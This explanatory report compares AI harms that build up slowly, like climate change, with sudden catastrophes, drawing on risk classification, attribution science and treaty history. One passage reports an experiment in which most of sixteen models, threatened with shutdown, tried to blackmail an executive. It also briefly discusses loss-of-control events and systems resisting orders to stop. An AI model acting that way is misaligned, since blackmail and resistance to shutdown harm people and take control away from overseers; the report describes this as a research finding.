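# Which AI risks resemble climate change and which resemble sudden catastrophe

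## What makes an AI risk resemble climate change or a sudden catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harms that differ greatly in speed and visibility. A chatbot that helps a criminal write malware may contribute to a single attack with a date, a victim and a culprit, but a gradual decline in the number of workers employers need has none of these. Writers on AI risk often suggest that some harms would build up over decades from many small contributions, as climate damage does, while others would arrive as suddenly as a nuclear explosion. The comparison matters for policy because governments have handled the two kinds of danger differently. Climate change is the standard example of stalled governance, since nearly everyone acknowledges the problem but no binding rule limits its cause fast enough. Several weapons and safety treaties, by contrast, followed a disaster.

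This report considers five kinds of AI harm. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Job displacement is the loss of paid work, or a fall in wages, when employers automate tasks that people used to do. Epistemic erosion is slow damage to people's judgement and to the shared sources, such as newspapers and scientific journals, that a society uses to settle what is true. A misuse incident is harm that people deliberately cause using AI, such as fraud, a cyberattack or, at worst, the release of a biological weapon. In a loss-of-control event, an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or operator set, without anyone directing it to.

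One common way to sort AI harms is by origin. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) separates misuse and accidents from systemic harms, which emerge from the actions of many agents and involve no single acute event. Bales counts lower wages and unemployment as systemic harms. He classes disinformation as misuse because somebody sends it, but part of the damage he describes, people coming to distrust reliable information, would affect a whole society and would not happen on any particular date. A harm's origin is therefore an imperfect guide to how it will look to the people who suffer it or have to govern it.

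### Accumulative and decisive risk

The closest existing distinction concerns existential risks, which could end in human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk decisive if it would cause an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe, typically through one superintelligent system. An accumulative risk consists of smaller disruptions that build up and interact, weakening society until some trigger causes a collapse. She compares accumulative risks to the rise of greenhouse gases, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a major problem. She draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, who had contrasted nuclear weapons, which came from an unpredictable breakthrough in the hands of a few powerful actors, with climate change, which results from the combined small effects of everyone's choices.

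Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control for decisive risks, similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of monitors for different sectors that share data, somewhat as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. The distinction can't be used to sort every AI risk, because it applies only to the largest catastrophes, and most job losses and frauds will never approach that size. The word "accumulative" also combines several properties, since it describes risks that are slow, have many sources and affect many people. Some examples can fit both categories. Kasirzadeh likens accumulative risk to the steady build-up of nuclear arsenals, in which each added weapon raises the danger a little, but the use of those weapons would be a decisive event.

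The public argument has also centred on nuclear weapons. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Writing for the London think tank Chatham House that June, Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, objected that nuclear weapons had posed a known and quantifiable danger from early on, whereas there was not yet hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They also objected that inspectors can detect traces of the plutonium or highly enriched uranium a bomb requires, while software requires neither. They preferred an agency modelled on the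 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

In *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation carried by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compared AI to nuclear winter, the cold and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war. They argued that AI disrupts global systems in uncertain and complex cascades, and gave disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media as examples already present. The business scholar Amar Bhidé rejected the comparison in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*. He argued that AI is evolving gradually through the efforts of very many people, as steam engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet did. He may be right about the technology, but that settles little about the harm, because a technology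 that develops or spreads gradually can do gradual damage, as fossil fuels did, or sudden damage, as aeroplanes do when they crash.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists similarities and differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Training an advanced model takes scarce chips, much as building a bomb takes enriched material. But private firms built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built only two, and a developer that has released a model openly can do little to stop its spread. Nuclear governance was also a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI had not yet caused mass deaths when the paper was written.

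These writers are partly answering different questions: how easily anyone could contain AI, how good the evidence of danger is, and how the harm would arrive. The last question determines whether a risk resembles climate change or a sudden catastrophe, and its answer varies among AI risks. A biological attack and a slow fall in wages would look quite different even if the same model contributed to both.

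### Diffuseness, delay and attributability

A harm is diffuse when many people each lose a little, rather than a few losing a great deal. Measuring diffuseness requires both the number of people harmed and the share of the total loss that falls on the worst hit. Suppose one harm costs ten million people $100 each and another costs a thousand people $1 million each. Both total $1 billion, but the worst-hit thousand bear 0.01 per cent of the loss in the first case and all of it in the second. Someone who has lost $1 million has good reason to hire a lawyer and call a legislator, while someone who has lost $100 may not even notice. The number of people harmed is not enough on its own, because a pandemic harms many millions of people but kills some of them, so it is widespread but not diffuse in the way a small price rise is.

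Delay is the time between the act that causes a harm and the point at which people recognise the harm. It includes the time before the damage occurs and the time before somebody notices it. The significance of a five-year delay depends on how long institutions need to respond. A response comes soon enough only if D + R is smaller than W, where D is the delay, R is the time governments then take to agree on a rule and bring it into force, and W is the time from the original act until the damage becomes irreversible.

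The response to ozone depletion gives some idea of R. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recounts that scientists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals common in refrigerators, might destroy stratospheric ozone. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out in 1987, and it entered into force in 1989. It took fifteen years to get from the first warning to a binding rule, in a case most people regard as a success. Suppose an AI harm took five years to recognise and became irreversible ten years after it began. At the same pace, a binding rule would take effect in year 20, a decade after the harm had become irreversible.

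Attributability is how confidently investigators can trace a harm to AI, then to a particular system, then to a responsible party. They can fail at any one of these steps and succeed at the others. They may know that AI wrote many false news stories but not which model, or know the model but disagree over whether its developer, the company that deployed it or the user is responsible. The anthrax letters of 2001, which Chin uses as a precedent for AI-assisted biological attack, killed five people and infected 17 others. Doctors identified the bacterium within days, but the FBI did not publicly name the man it held responsible until 2008.

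Confidence in the whole chain is usually lower than confidence in any part of it. If an investigator gives the three links probabilities of 80, 70 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all three hold is about 34 per cent.

### How much of a harm does a cause explain?

Often nobody can observe the first link directly. A hot summer, a case of lung cancer or a lost job can have several causes, and one case looks much like another. Epidemiologists and climate scientists then fall back on probabilities. If P0 is the probability of the harm without the cause, and P1 the probability with it, then:

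attributable fraction = 1 − P0/P1

The attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without the cause. If N people are exposed to the cause, N × P1 of them suffer the harm, and N × P0 would have suffered it anyway. The excess is N × (P1 − P0). Dividing this by the total number of cases, N × P1, gives (P1 − P0)/P1, or 1 − P0/P1.

If nothing distinguishes the cases from each other, this share is also the probability that the cause explains any one of them. It exceeds one half only when P0/P1 is below one half, meaning that the cause more than doubles the risk. A cause that raises a risk by 80 per cent accounts for 44 per cent of the cases. It may have injured thousands of people, but any given person with the injury would probably have suffered it anyway. That is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs in any court that asks whether a cause "more likely than not" explains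 their injury. The calculation assumes that the cause only adds cases. If it also hastens or worsens cases that would have occurred anyway, the share understates its effect.

The first study to apply such reasoning to a weather event examined the European heatwave of 2003. The heatwave killed 15,000 people in France in August alone, according to Carbon Brief. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) chose a mean summer temperature that a large region of Europe had exceeded in 2003 but in no other year since the record began in 1851, and estimated how much human influence had changed the risk of exceeding it. They concluded, with more than 90 per cent confidence, that human influence had at least doubled that risk. They did not ask whether climate change had caused the heatwave, because almost any such weather might have occurred by chance in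 an unmodified climate. They call this "an ill-posed question" in a passage reproduced in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave* (2004).

*Attribution of singular weather events to climate change*, in the Encyclopedia of the Environment, reports that the study's central estimate was a fourfold increase, with a range from twofold to tenfold. With P1 four times P0, the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent, with a range from 50 to 90 per cent. The IPCC (2007) gave the same formula and called it the "fraction of attributable risk".

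A later study, which Carbon Brief also reported, extended the calculation from temperatures to deaths. It attributed 506 of 735 heatwave deaths in Paris (69 per cent) and 64 of 315 in London (20 per cent) to human influence on the climate. A bereaved family in Paris could therefore say that climate change more likely than not explained the death. A family in London could not, even though, on this estimate, 64 people there would have lived through that same summer without climate change.

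All of this concerns the link to human influence in general. In a paper published alongside the 2004 study, the physicist Myles Allen and the lawyer Richard Lord considered who should answer for that influence. They suggested, according to HealthDay, that a substantial fraction of the excess carbon dioxide might be traced to the products of a few dozen major companies. Responsibility may be no harder to trace for AI. Klyman and Piliero speak of tens of firms and countries developing it, so the list of candidates could be short once someone had established the earlier links.

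In a hypothetical region with 100,000 pensioners, telephone fraudsters normally cheat 200 of them a year. After cheap voice-cloning software goes on sale, the number rises to 300, with nothing else changing. The annual probability of being cheated rises from 0.002 (P0) to 0.003 (P1), so the attributable fraction is 33 per cent. AI caused 100 of the 300 losses, but nobody can identify which ones. If three cloning programs share the market equally, the probability that a particular program caused a particular victim's loss is about 11 per cent.

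Now suppose one victim recorded the call, and the audio contains a watermark from one of the programs. The regional statistics matter much less for this victim. The software was certainly used, though a persuasive fraudster might have succeeded with an ordinary voice. Some of the five harms leave this kind of evidence more often than others. A cyberattack or an AI agent that exceeds its permissions will often leave logs, but a lost job or a mistaken belief seldom leaves evidence of what caused it.

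### Slow harms with known causes, sudden harms without them

Climate change is diffuse, delayed and hard to attribute in the single case, but these three properties vary independently. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, usually appears decades after the patient breathed in asbestos fibres. It is so rare in people who were never exposed to asbestos that almost all cases in exposed people can be attributed to it, and employment records can often link the exposure to a company. Lung cancer in a smoker who worked with asbestos is harder to attribute, though the exposure is the same and the delay is similar. Ozone depletion was slow and global, but scientists still traced it to one family of industrial chemicals.

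A pandemic can be the reverse. COVID-19 spread around the world within months of the first known cases, and the harm and its immediate cause were clear. But researchers and governments still dispute whether the virus passed naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory. That leaves the responsible party in dispute, and any new rule about laboratories or animal markets would have to rest on identifying one.

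Regulators and courts could likewise handle a slow AI harm routinely if it could be traced to its cause as specifically as mesothelioma can be traced to asbestos. After a sudden blackout, governments could argue for years over whether a software fault, a foreign attack or an AI agent had caused it.

### Two existing classifications

Risk researchers have long held that sorting risks takes more than probability and extent of damage. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) adds six criteria: uncertainty, geographic spread, persistence over time, reversibility, the delay between an initial event and its damage, and the potential to mobilise the public. It then groups risks by which of their qualities are extreme, into six classes with names from Greek myth.

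| Class | Probability | Damage | Other marked feature | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | low | high | none decisive | nuclear power plants, dams |
| Cyclops | uncertain | high | none decisive | earthquakes, AIDS |
| Pythia | uncertain | uncertain | none decisive | sudden climatic shifts, BSE |
| Pandora's box | uncertain | uncertain | high persistence | persistent organic pollutants |
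| Cassandra | high | high | long delay | gradual climate change, loss of biodiversity |
| Medusa | low | low | strong public mobilisation | electromagnetic fields |

Klinke and Renn place gradual climate change in their Cassandra class of risks and abrupt climate shifts in their Pythia class. They argue that the long delay before harm in the Cassandra class creates a false impression of safety, and that people use the hope of finding a remedy in time as an excuse for doing nothing. They say regulators would certainly intervene if the delay were shorter.

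Slow AI harms fit the Cassandra class less well than the climate analogy suggests. A Cassandra risk has a known probability and magnitude, but few people listen to warnings about it. Gradual disempowerment is a distant harm like climate change, but its probability and magnitude are unknown, and competent people dispute whether the danger exists. It is therefore closer to the Pythia or Pandora's box class, and people who warn of it cannot offer estimates like those of climate scientists.

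The main omission from Klinke and Renn's eight criteria, for the present question, is attributability. Geographic spread is also a poor substitute for diffuseness, since a harm that costs everyone a day's pay would score the same as one that ruins everyone. Delay, as they define it, ends when the damage occurs, whether or not anyone has recognised it. Mobilisation is the criterion closest to politics, and it includes the public's sense that risks and benefits are unfairly distributed. However, the class based on it is for risks that experts consider small, so a deadly event that enraged the public would have to go in another class.

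Chin's paper applies a similar approach to AI. It covers six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin describes each on seven dimensions:

- intent, whether anyone means the harm
- competency, whether the model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
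- entity, whether humans or AI systems act
- polarity, whether one agent is at work or many
- linearity, whether the causal path is direct or runs through feedback and cascades
- reach, whether the harm stays with those involved in the activity or spills over to others
- order, whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on effect

Chin classifies the weapons, cyber and sudden loss-of-control risks in almost the same way, with one competent agent and a direct path to harm. Gradual loss of control is classified as unintentional and non-linear, and it involves many agents. This contrast is close to the one between a sudden catastrophe and climate change, although Chin's scheme has no dimension for time and "sudden" and "gradual" appear only in the names of the risks.

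Attributability is not one of Chin's dimensions either, though polarity comes close, because Chin notes that in multi-agent cases the cause of a harm cannot be traced back to a single agent. But a lone attacker may never be found, and a harm from many interacting systems may plainly be the work of AI. Reach does not measure diffuseness either. Chin rates a biological attack and a gradual loss of control as "internalized", meaning that their effects fall mainly on those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with the victims of a released pathogen. Some ratings are also inconsistent within the paper. For gradual loss of control, the text describes competency and order as variable, but the summary table gives each a fixed value. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. The paper treats job displacement as a step toward gradual loss of control and discusses epistemic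 harm briefly under geopolitical conflict.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Classifying harms does not explain when governments act on them. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon, harmful events that draw attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. This timing matters because it gives officials and industry little chance to prepare an account of the problem before everyone else hears of it. The definition therefore includes a short delay. Birkland also expected the harm to fall on a particular place or community, which rules out the most diffuse harms, but he did not require that anyone know who was to blame.

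A new rule requires more than public attention. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described a policy window as a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. These develop largely independently, so officials may have a proposal for years before a problem arises that it could be used to address. A focusing event can supply the problem and sometimes shift the politics, but the solution has to exist already, or nearly so, and it has to act on a cause. If investigators cannot establish which system failed or who was running it, legislators may be unable to agree on what to regulate, even with the public's full attention.

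## Why have climate damage and weather disasters not forced binding limits?

Climate change has had most of what Kingdon thought a new rule needed. Governments acknowledged the problem in the UN climate convention of 1992, engineers have developed substitutes for much of the fossil fuel in use, and floods and heatwaves regularly draw attention to the danger. Some binding limits followed, but none covers the world's emissions as a whole. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. The European Union caps emissions from its power stations and heavy industry. The Paris Agreement of 2015 obliges each member to submit a pledge, but not to fulfil it.

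In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculated that emissions would have to fall 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, from 2025 levels, to minimise the overshoot of 1.5°C of warming. National pledges, if fully delivered, would cut them by only 5 to 8 per cent and 11 to 15 per cent, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). UNEP expected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries kept their pledges. A year earlier, its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had estimated 2.3 to 2.5°C if pledges were kept. UNEP blamed the worse outlook on the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and on revised estimates of past emissions, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). In November the annual UN climate summit, COP31 in Antalya, ended without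 an overall political agreement for the first time since 2009. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and more than 130 countries refused a text without one, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out over the wording although many developing countries were willing to accept it. Delegates took binding decisions on other items but could not agree on the work programme for cutting emissions.

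### Costs now, benefits later, victims elsewhere

Most of the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide arrives within about a decade, but it lasts for centuries, so much of the damage falls on people who are not yet alive. A government that limits emissions imposes costs on today's voters for benefits that come mostly after it has left office. Economists express the problem by discounting. If a policy prevents damage worth B in t years, and r is the annual discount rate, then:

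present value = B / (1 + r)^t

At an annual discount rate of 5 per cent, preventing $100 of damage fifty years from now is worth about $9 today, while at 1 per cent it is worth about $61. Economists disagree over the right rate, and the same policy can look wasteful or cheap depending on which they choose.

Delay in recognising the harm is a smaller part of the explanation. Governments had recognised climate change by 1992 at the latest, and they have been negotiating for more than three decades since. In the inequality D + R < W, the long delay has been in R, the time governments take to respond. Early warning of a slow AI harm would help, but the climate record gives little reason to expect a binding rule soon afterwards.

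Climate damage costs most people a little more for food or insurance, but it can ruin those worst hit. Sea-level rise of five to ten centimetres by 2050 could double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific, according to a UN assessment of September 2026 reported by Health Policy Watch. The assessment warned small island states that "the collapse of habitability has already begun". Island governments have demanded action for decades, but they have little power over the states that would have to act. The G20 countries produce three-quarters of global emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Concentrated losses create political pressure mainly when the losers can sue, vote against or bargain with the people responsible.

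Scientists are confident that human emissions have warmed the planet, but it is hard to attribute any particular loss to particular emissions, because each contributes almost nothing. On UNEP's figures, five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate total about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. A country responsible for 1 per cent of that total could stop emitting for five years and lower the peak by about 0.001°C. Its government could not show voters any flood it had prevented, and a flood victim abroad could not trace the damage to any particular tonne of carbon.

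### Do weather disasters change policy?

Climate change also contributes to sudden disasters, so slow, scattered damage cannot fully explain the lack of binding limits. The European heatwave of 2003 had thousands of identifiable victims, and a severe flood can meet every part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Such disasters have given governments many occasions to limit the underlying cause, so a sudden disaster is not enough by itself to produce limits.

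*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters lead governments to prepare better for the next one. Under a 2005 UN agreement, governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. The study compared the change in each of 85 countries' average scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of disasters in the first period and the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses, each relative to the country's own long-run average. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not report more of it, and the correlation was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their normal level, including Japan's losses from the 2011 tsunami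 and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile's score rose by 0.85, while Japan's did not change.

The study is limited evidence about climate policy because its scores measure preparedness rather than emissions, and its disasters include earthquakes and epidemics. Governments may also grade themselves generously. Severity is another problem, because the study measures it against each country's own history. Australia counts as hard hit because 21 deaths in storms and floods brought its death rate to nearly three times its average. Canada had 15 deaths and falls well below its average. Twenty-one deaths over several years are unlikely to act as a focusing event, so the study is better evidence against the idea that more disasters bring more policy than against the idea that a rare catastrophe can bring it.

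Individual disasters have changed policy. Nohrstedt and his co-authors mention the EU's flood-prevention policy after the floods of 2002 and the Indian Ocean warning system after the tsunami of 2004. France also adopted a national heatwave plan in 2004. These measures protect people from water and heat but do not limit the emissions that make some floods and heatwaves worse. In Kingdon's terms, a weather disaster opens a window for the most readily available solution. Relief payments, dikes and sirens help the affected district within a few years, while an emissions cut by the same government would hardly alter the district's next flood. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* used a monthly survey of more than 600,000 Germans, taken before and after the floods of 2021, to examine demand for climate policy, and concluded that voters preferred disaster relief to climate action.

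Politicians also respond weakly. *Extreme Weather Events Do Not Increase Political Parties' Environmental Attention* (Stoetzer, Klüver and colleagues, 2024) used a program to classify more than 260,000 press releases by topic. They came from 68 parties in nine European countries between 2010 and 2020, according to the London School of Economics, where one of the researchers works. The study compared changes in parties' attention to the environment after fatal storms, floods, wildfires and extreme temperatures with changes where no such event had occurred. Only Green parties paid more attention. Press releases don't measure lawmaking directly, but parties that pay no more attention to the environment after a disaster are unlikely to be preparing limits on emissions.

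Disasters may also help opponents of climate policy. Tobias Gerhard Schminke of Europe Elects, which tracks European polls, told the radio station KTTZ (2026) that extreme weather was one factor in the rise of far-right parties. This is one analyst's view, and the same broadcast gave immigration and distrust of politics as the main drivers.

### Does bad weather change minds?

Research is mixed on whether people's experience of weather affects their beliefs about climate change, concern about it or support for policies. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on this question. Of the 32 that relied on people's own reports of their experience, 27 found a link. But people who already worry about global warming are more likely to report that they have felt its effects, so belief may influence reported experience rather than the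 reverse.

Papers that used weather records avoided this problem and found weaker effects. Several US studies linked warm spells to greater concern, but the effect was small and faded as the heat passed. The largest, with 348,500 respondents between 1999 and 2017, found slightly more worry in states and years with higher average temperatures. The few studies that followed changes in opinion over time generally found little or no effect. Results for disasters were mixed. British flood victims were more concerned about climate change in some studies but not in another, and in four US communities struck by tornadoes or wildfires, living closer to the damage made no difference to opinion.

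Some later work is more encouraging. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) found that support for environmental ballot measures in California rose by five to six percentage points within five kilometres of a recent wildfire. The effect almost disappeared beyond fifteen kilometres and was close to zero in Republican areas. A disaster can therefore change votes on climate policy, but apparently only among people who live very near it and belong to a party that already accepts its connection to climate change.

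In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (2025), Viktoria Cologna and colleagues report a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. They estimated what share of each population had been exposed to extreme weather and asked respondents whether they linked such events to climate change. Exposure to most types of event did not predict support for climate policies, but linking the events to climate change predicted support for all five policies in the survey. The survey cannot show whether the belief or the support came first, since people who already favour climate policy may be more likely to attribute a storm to climate change. If the belief comes first, a disaster, whether from climate change or AI, will produce little demand for limits unless the public connects it to the cause those limits would address.

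### What event attribution can establish

Scientists can now establish part of that connection quickly. After a heatwave or flood, researchers define the event by its area, duration and intensity. They then use weather records and climate models to estimate how much more likely climate change made it, and how much hotter or wetter. The change in likelihood gives the attributable fraction, which is the share of the event's probability due to climate change. The research group World Weather Attribution often publishes results within days or weeks. Researchers are most confident about heat, less confident about heavy rain and drought, and least confident about small, violent storms such as tornadoes, which climate models simulate poorly.

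Estimates of how much warming intensified a disaster can give a very different impression from estimates of how much it raised the disaster's likelihood. After the Russian heatwave of 2010, one team concluded that its intensity was mainly natural, and another that warming had greatly raised the chance of record heat. Friederike Otto and colleagues (2012) showed that both could be right. An unusual weather pattern accounted for most of the extra heat, but heat of that severity had become about three times as frequent since the 1960s, from once in 99 years to once in 33. A government that wanted to avoid blame could accurately quote the finding that the intensity was mainly natural. The death toll also depends on warnings, housing and the age of the population, so neither estimate fully explains it.

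Researchers can extend the calculation to individual companies, but the result depends on the comparison they choose. Yann Quilcaille and colleagues (2025) studied 213 heatwaves and the emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. They calculated that even the smallest contributor's emissions, added to a pre-industrial climate, would have made possible 16 heatwaves that were otherwise virtually impossible. But subtracting that producer's emissions from today's climate would leave the same heatwaves almost as likely. Courts commonly ask whether a loss would have occurred without the defendant's conduct, and nearly every emitter can say that it would have.

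Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE for about half a per cent of the cost of protecting his town from a swollen glacial lake, to match RWE's estimated share of historical industrial emissions. In 2025 a court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its contribution, but dismissed his claim because the flood risk to his own house was too low. Such claims might work better for an AI harm with a few large contributors than for climate change, if someone could measure each contribution.

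### Threats with and without a culprit

Psychologists have offered another reason for the weak response. In a 2006 Los Angeles Times essay, Daniel Gilbert of Harvard University argued that people react most strongly to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and abrupt. Global warming has none of these features. Nobody burns petrol to warm the planet, and temperatures rise too slowly for anyone to feel the change. In *Climate Change and Moral Judgement* (2012), Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff made a similar argument about moral intuition. They added that the problem is complex and abstract, and that its victims seem far away in space and time. They also argued that uncertainty encourages wishful thinking, and that people who feel accused of causing harm look for reasons to deny it.

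This account helps explain why weather disasters have not produced limits. A flood is abrupt and immediate, but to most people it still looks like an act of nature, with no one to be angry with. The account is less convincing as an explanation for the lack of binding rules in general. Nobody intended to damage the ozone layer either, yet governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Cologna and colleagues also found that most people already support climate policies. The psychological barriers may keep that support from becoming urgent, but they cannot explain why governments fail to act on what most people say they want.

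Unlike carbon dioxide, an AI agent can appear to act intentionally. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) describes an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. It placed sixteen models in a simulated company, gave them access to its emails and threatened them with shutdown. Most tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Many people will see blackmail as deliberate wrongdoing, even if philosophers dispute whether a model intends anything. Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, expects the gravest danger to come from indifference rather than malice, as when builders destroy an ants' nest that is in their way. Even so, a system that resisted an order to stop would seem far more like a culprit than a warming atmosphere does.

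That advantage applies mainly to loss-of-control events and to misuse, where a person intends the harm. A thousand companies that each replace a few clerks with software resemble ordinary emitters, since each pursues a lawful purpose and none means to weaken the position of workers in general. Anger at a machine could also divert attention from its developer, whom a law would have to bind.

### Free riding and measurement

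A rival explanation for stalled climate policy is free riding, in which each country hopes to benefit from other countries' emissions cuts without making its own. That incentive would remain even if everyone felt the harm immediately and knew its cause. It could also block an agreement on a plainly dangerous form of AI, because a state that held back would bear all the disadvantages of its restraint while its rivals shared the benefits.

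Climate negotiators can at least argue about agreed physical quantities. Chatonsky points to thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and to a settled vocabulary that AI risk lacks. The measurements are imperfect. Mail & Guardian reported that UNEP estimated 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 0.1 billion below 2024, but that the uncertainty was too great to tell whether emissions were falling. Even so, governments can express a limit in tonnes, compare it with a country's record and calculate how far short a pledge falls. Nobody has an equivalent unit for the loss of human influence over a state or for a society's declining ability to settle what is true. Employment is a partial exception because statistical offices already count jobs and wages, though their figures seldom show why a job disappeared.

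## When have disasters led to treaties, and when did treaties come without one?

Governments have signed treaties after some disasters, sometimes within months, but other disasters led to no treaty, and weather disasters have not led to binding limits on emissions. Governments have also signed treaties without a disaster to prompt them. People who write about AI governance often expect treaties to follow a warning shot, an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible, and they usually cite Chernobyl as the precedent. The intervals below run from the event, or from the first strong evidence of a continuing harm, to the date governments signed or adopted the rule.

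| Event or evidence | Binding international rule | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gas attack at Ypres, April 1915 | Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | 10 years |
| Castle Bravo fallout, March 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 years |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, June 1963; Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 8 and 9 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance, September 1986 | 5 months |
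| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 23 years |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | none | – |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | none | – |
| COVID-19, December 2019 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 5 years |
| no disaster | Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | – |
| no disaster | Protocol on blinding lasers, October 1995 | – |
| Landmine injuries, international campaign from 1992 | Mine Ban Convention, December 1997 | 5 years |
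| Studies linking smoking to lung cancer, 1950 | Tobacco control convention, May 2003 | 53 years |
| Ozone hypothesis, 1974; ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years; 2 years |

### Disasters that a binding rule followed

German troops made the first large poison gas attack of the First World War near Ypres in April 1915. By 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 people and injured perhaps a million more. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, restoring and widening an 1899 promise by the main European powers not to fire projectiles designed only to spread poison gas. The Protocol still allowed states to make and store the weapons, and many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind. Italy was already a party when it used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. Governments did not agree to ban possession of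 chemical weapons until 1993.

The ban on nuclear testing followed two events of different kinds. The first was in March 1954, when the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, but formal negotiations began only in 1958 and soon stalled over inspection. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or underground explosions, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying.

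The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a near miss. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the crisis, and the following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests to avoid a dispute over inspections. Historians commonly credit the crisis with making both leaders more willing to compromise, although each also had other motives, such as hindering China's nuclear programme. The treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but the superpowers kept testing underground and building weapons.

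Governments moved faster after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and states adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) exactly five months later. Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state must report the time, place and nature of any accident whose fallout might endanger another country. This addressed the Soviet government's failure to tell anyone abroad before Swedish instruments detected the radiation. The second convention covers help for a country that has had an accident. The first entered into force in October 1986 and the second in February 1987.

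Political will was only part of the reason for this speed, according to Stephen Burns, a US nuclear regulator who reviewed the history in *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018), a journal of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Negotiators confined themselves to notification and assistance, because a debate about how to build safe reactors would have turned into an argument over Soviet designs. They could also start from guidelines that IAEA experts had completed in 1984 and 1985. And they kept the wording so loose that states could largely decide for themselves how to comply, which Burns illustrates by quoting another nuclear lawyer, Carlton Stoiber, who complained of "weasel words".

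States took much longer to agree on reactor safety itself, the question they had put off. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the accident. It requires them to report on their own safety measures for what the IAEA calls "peer review" at meetings held every three years, and it contains few detailed standards. The five-month interval therefore applies to a duty to report accidents, which costs a government much less than rebuilding its reactors.

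### Disasters with no treaty, or a late one

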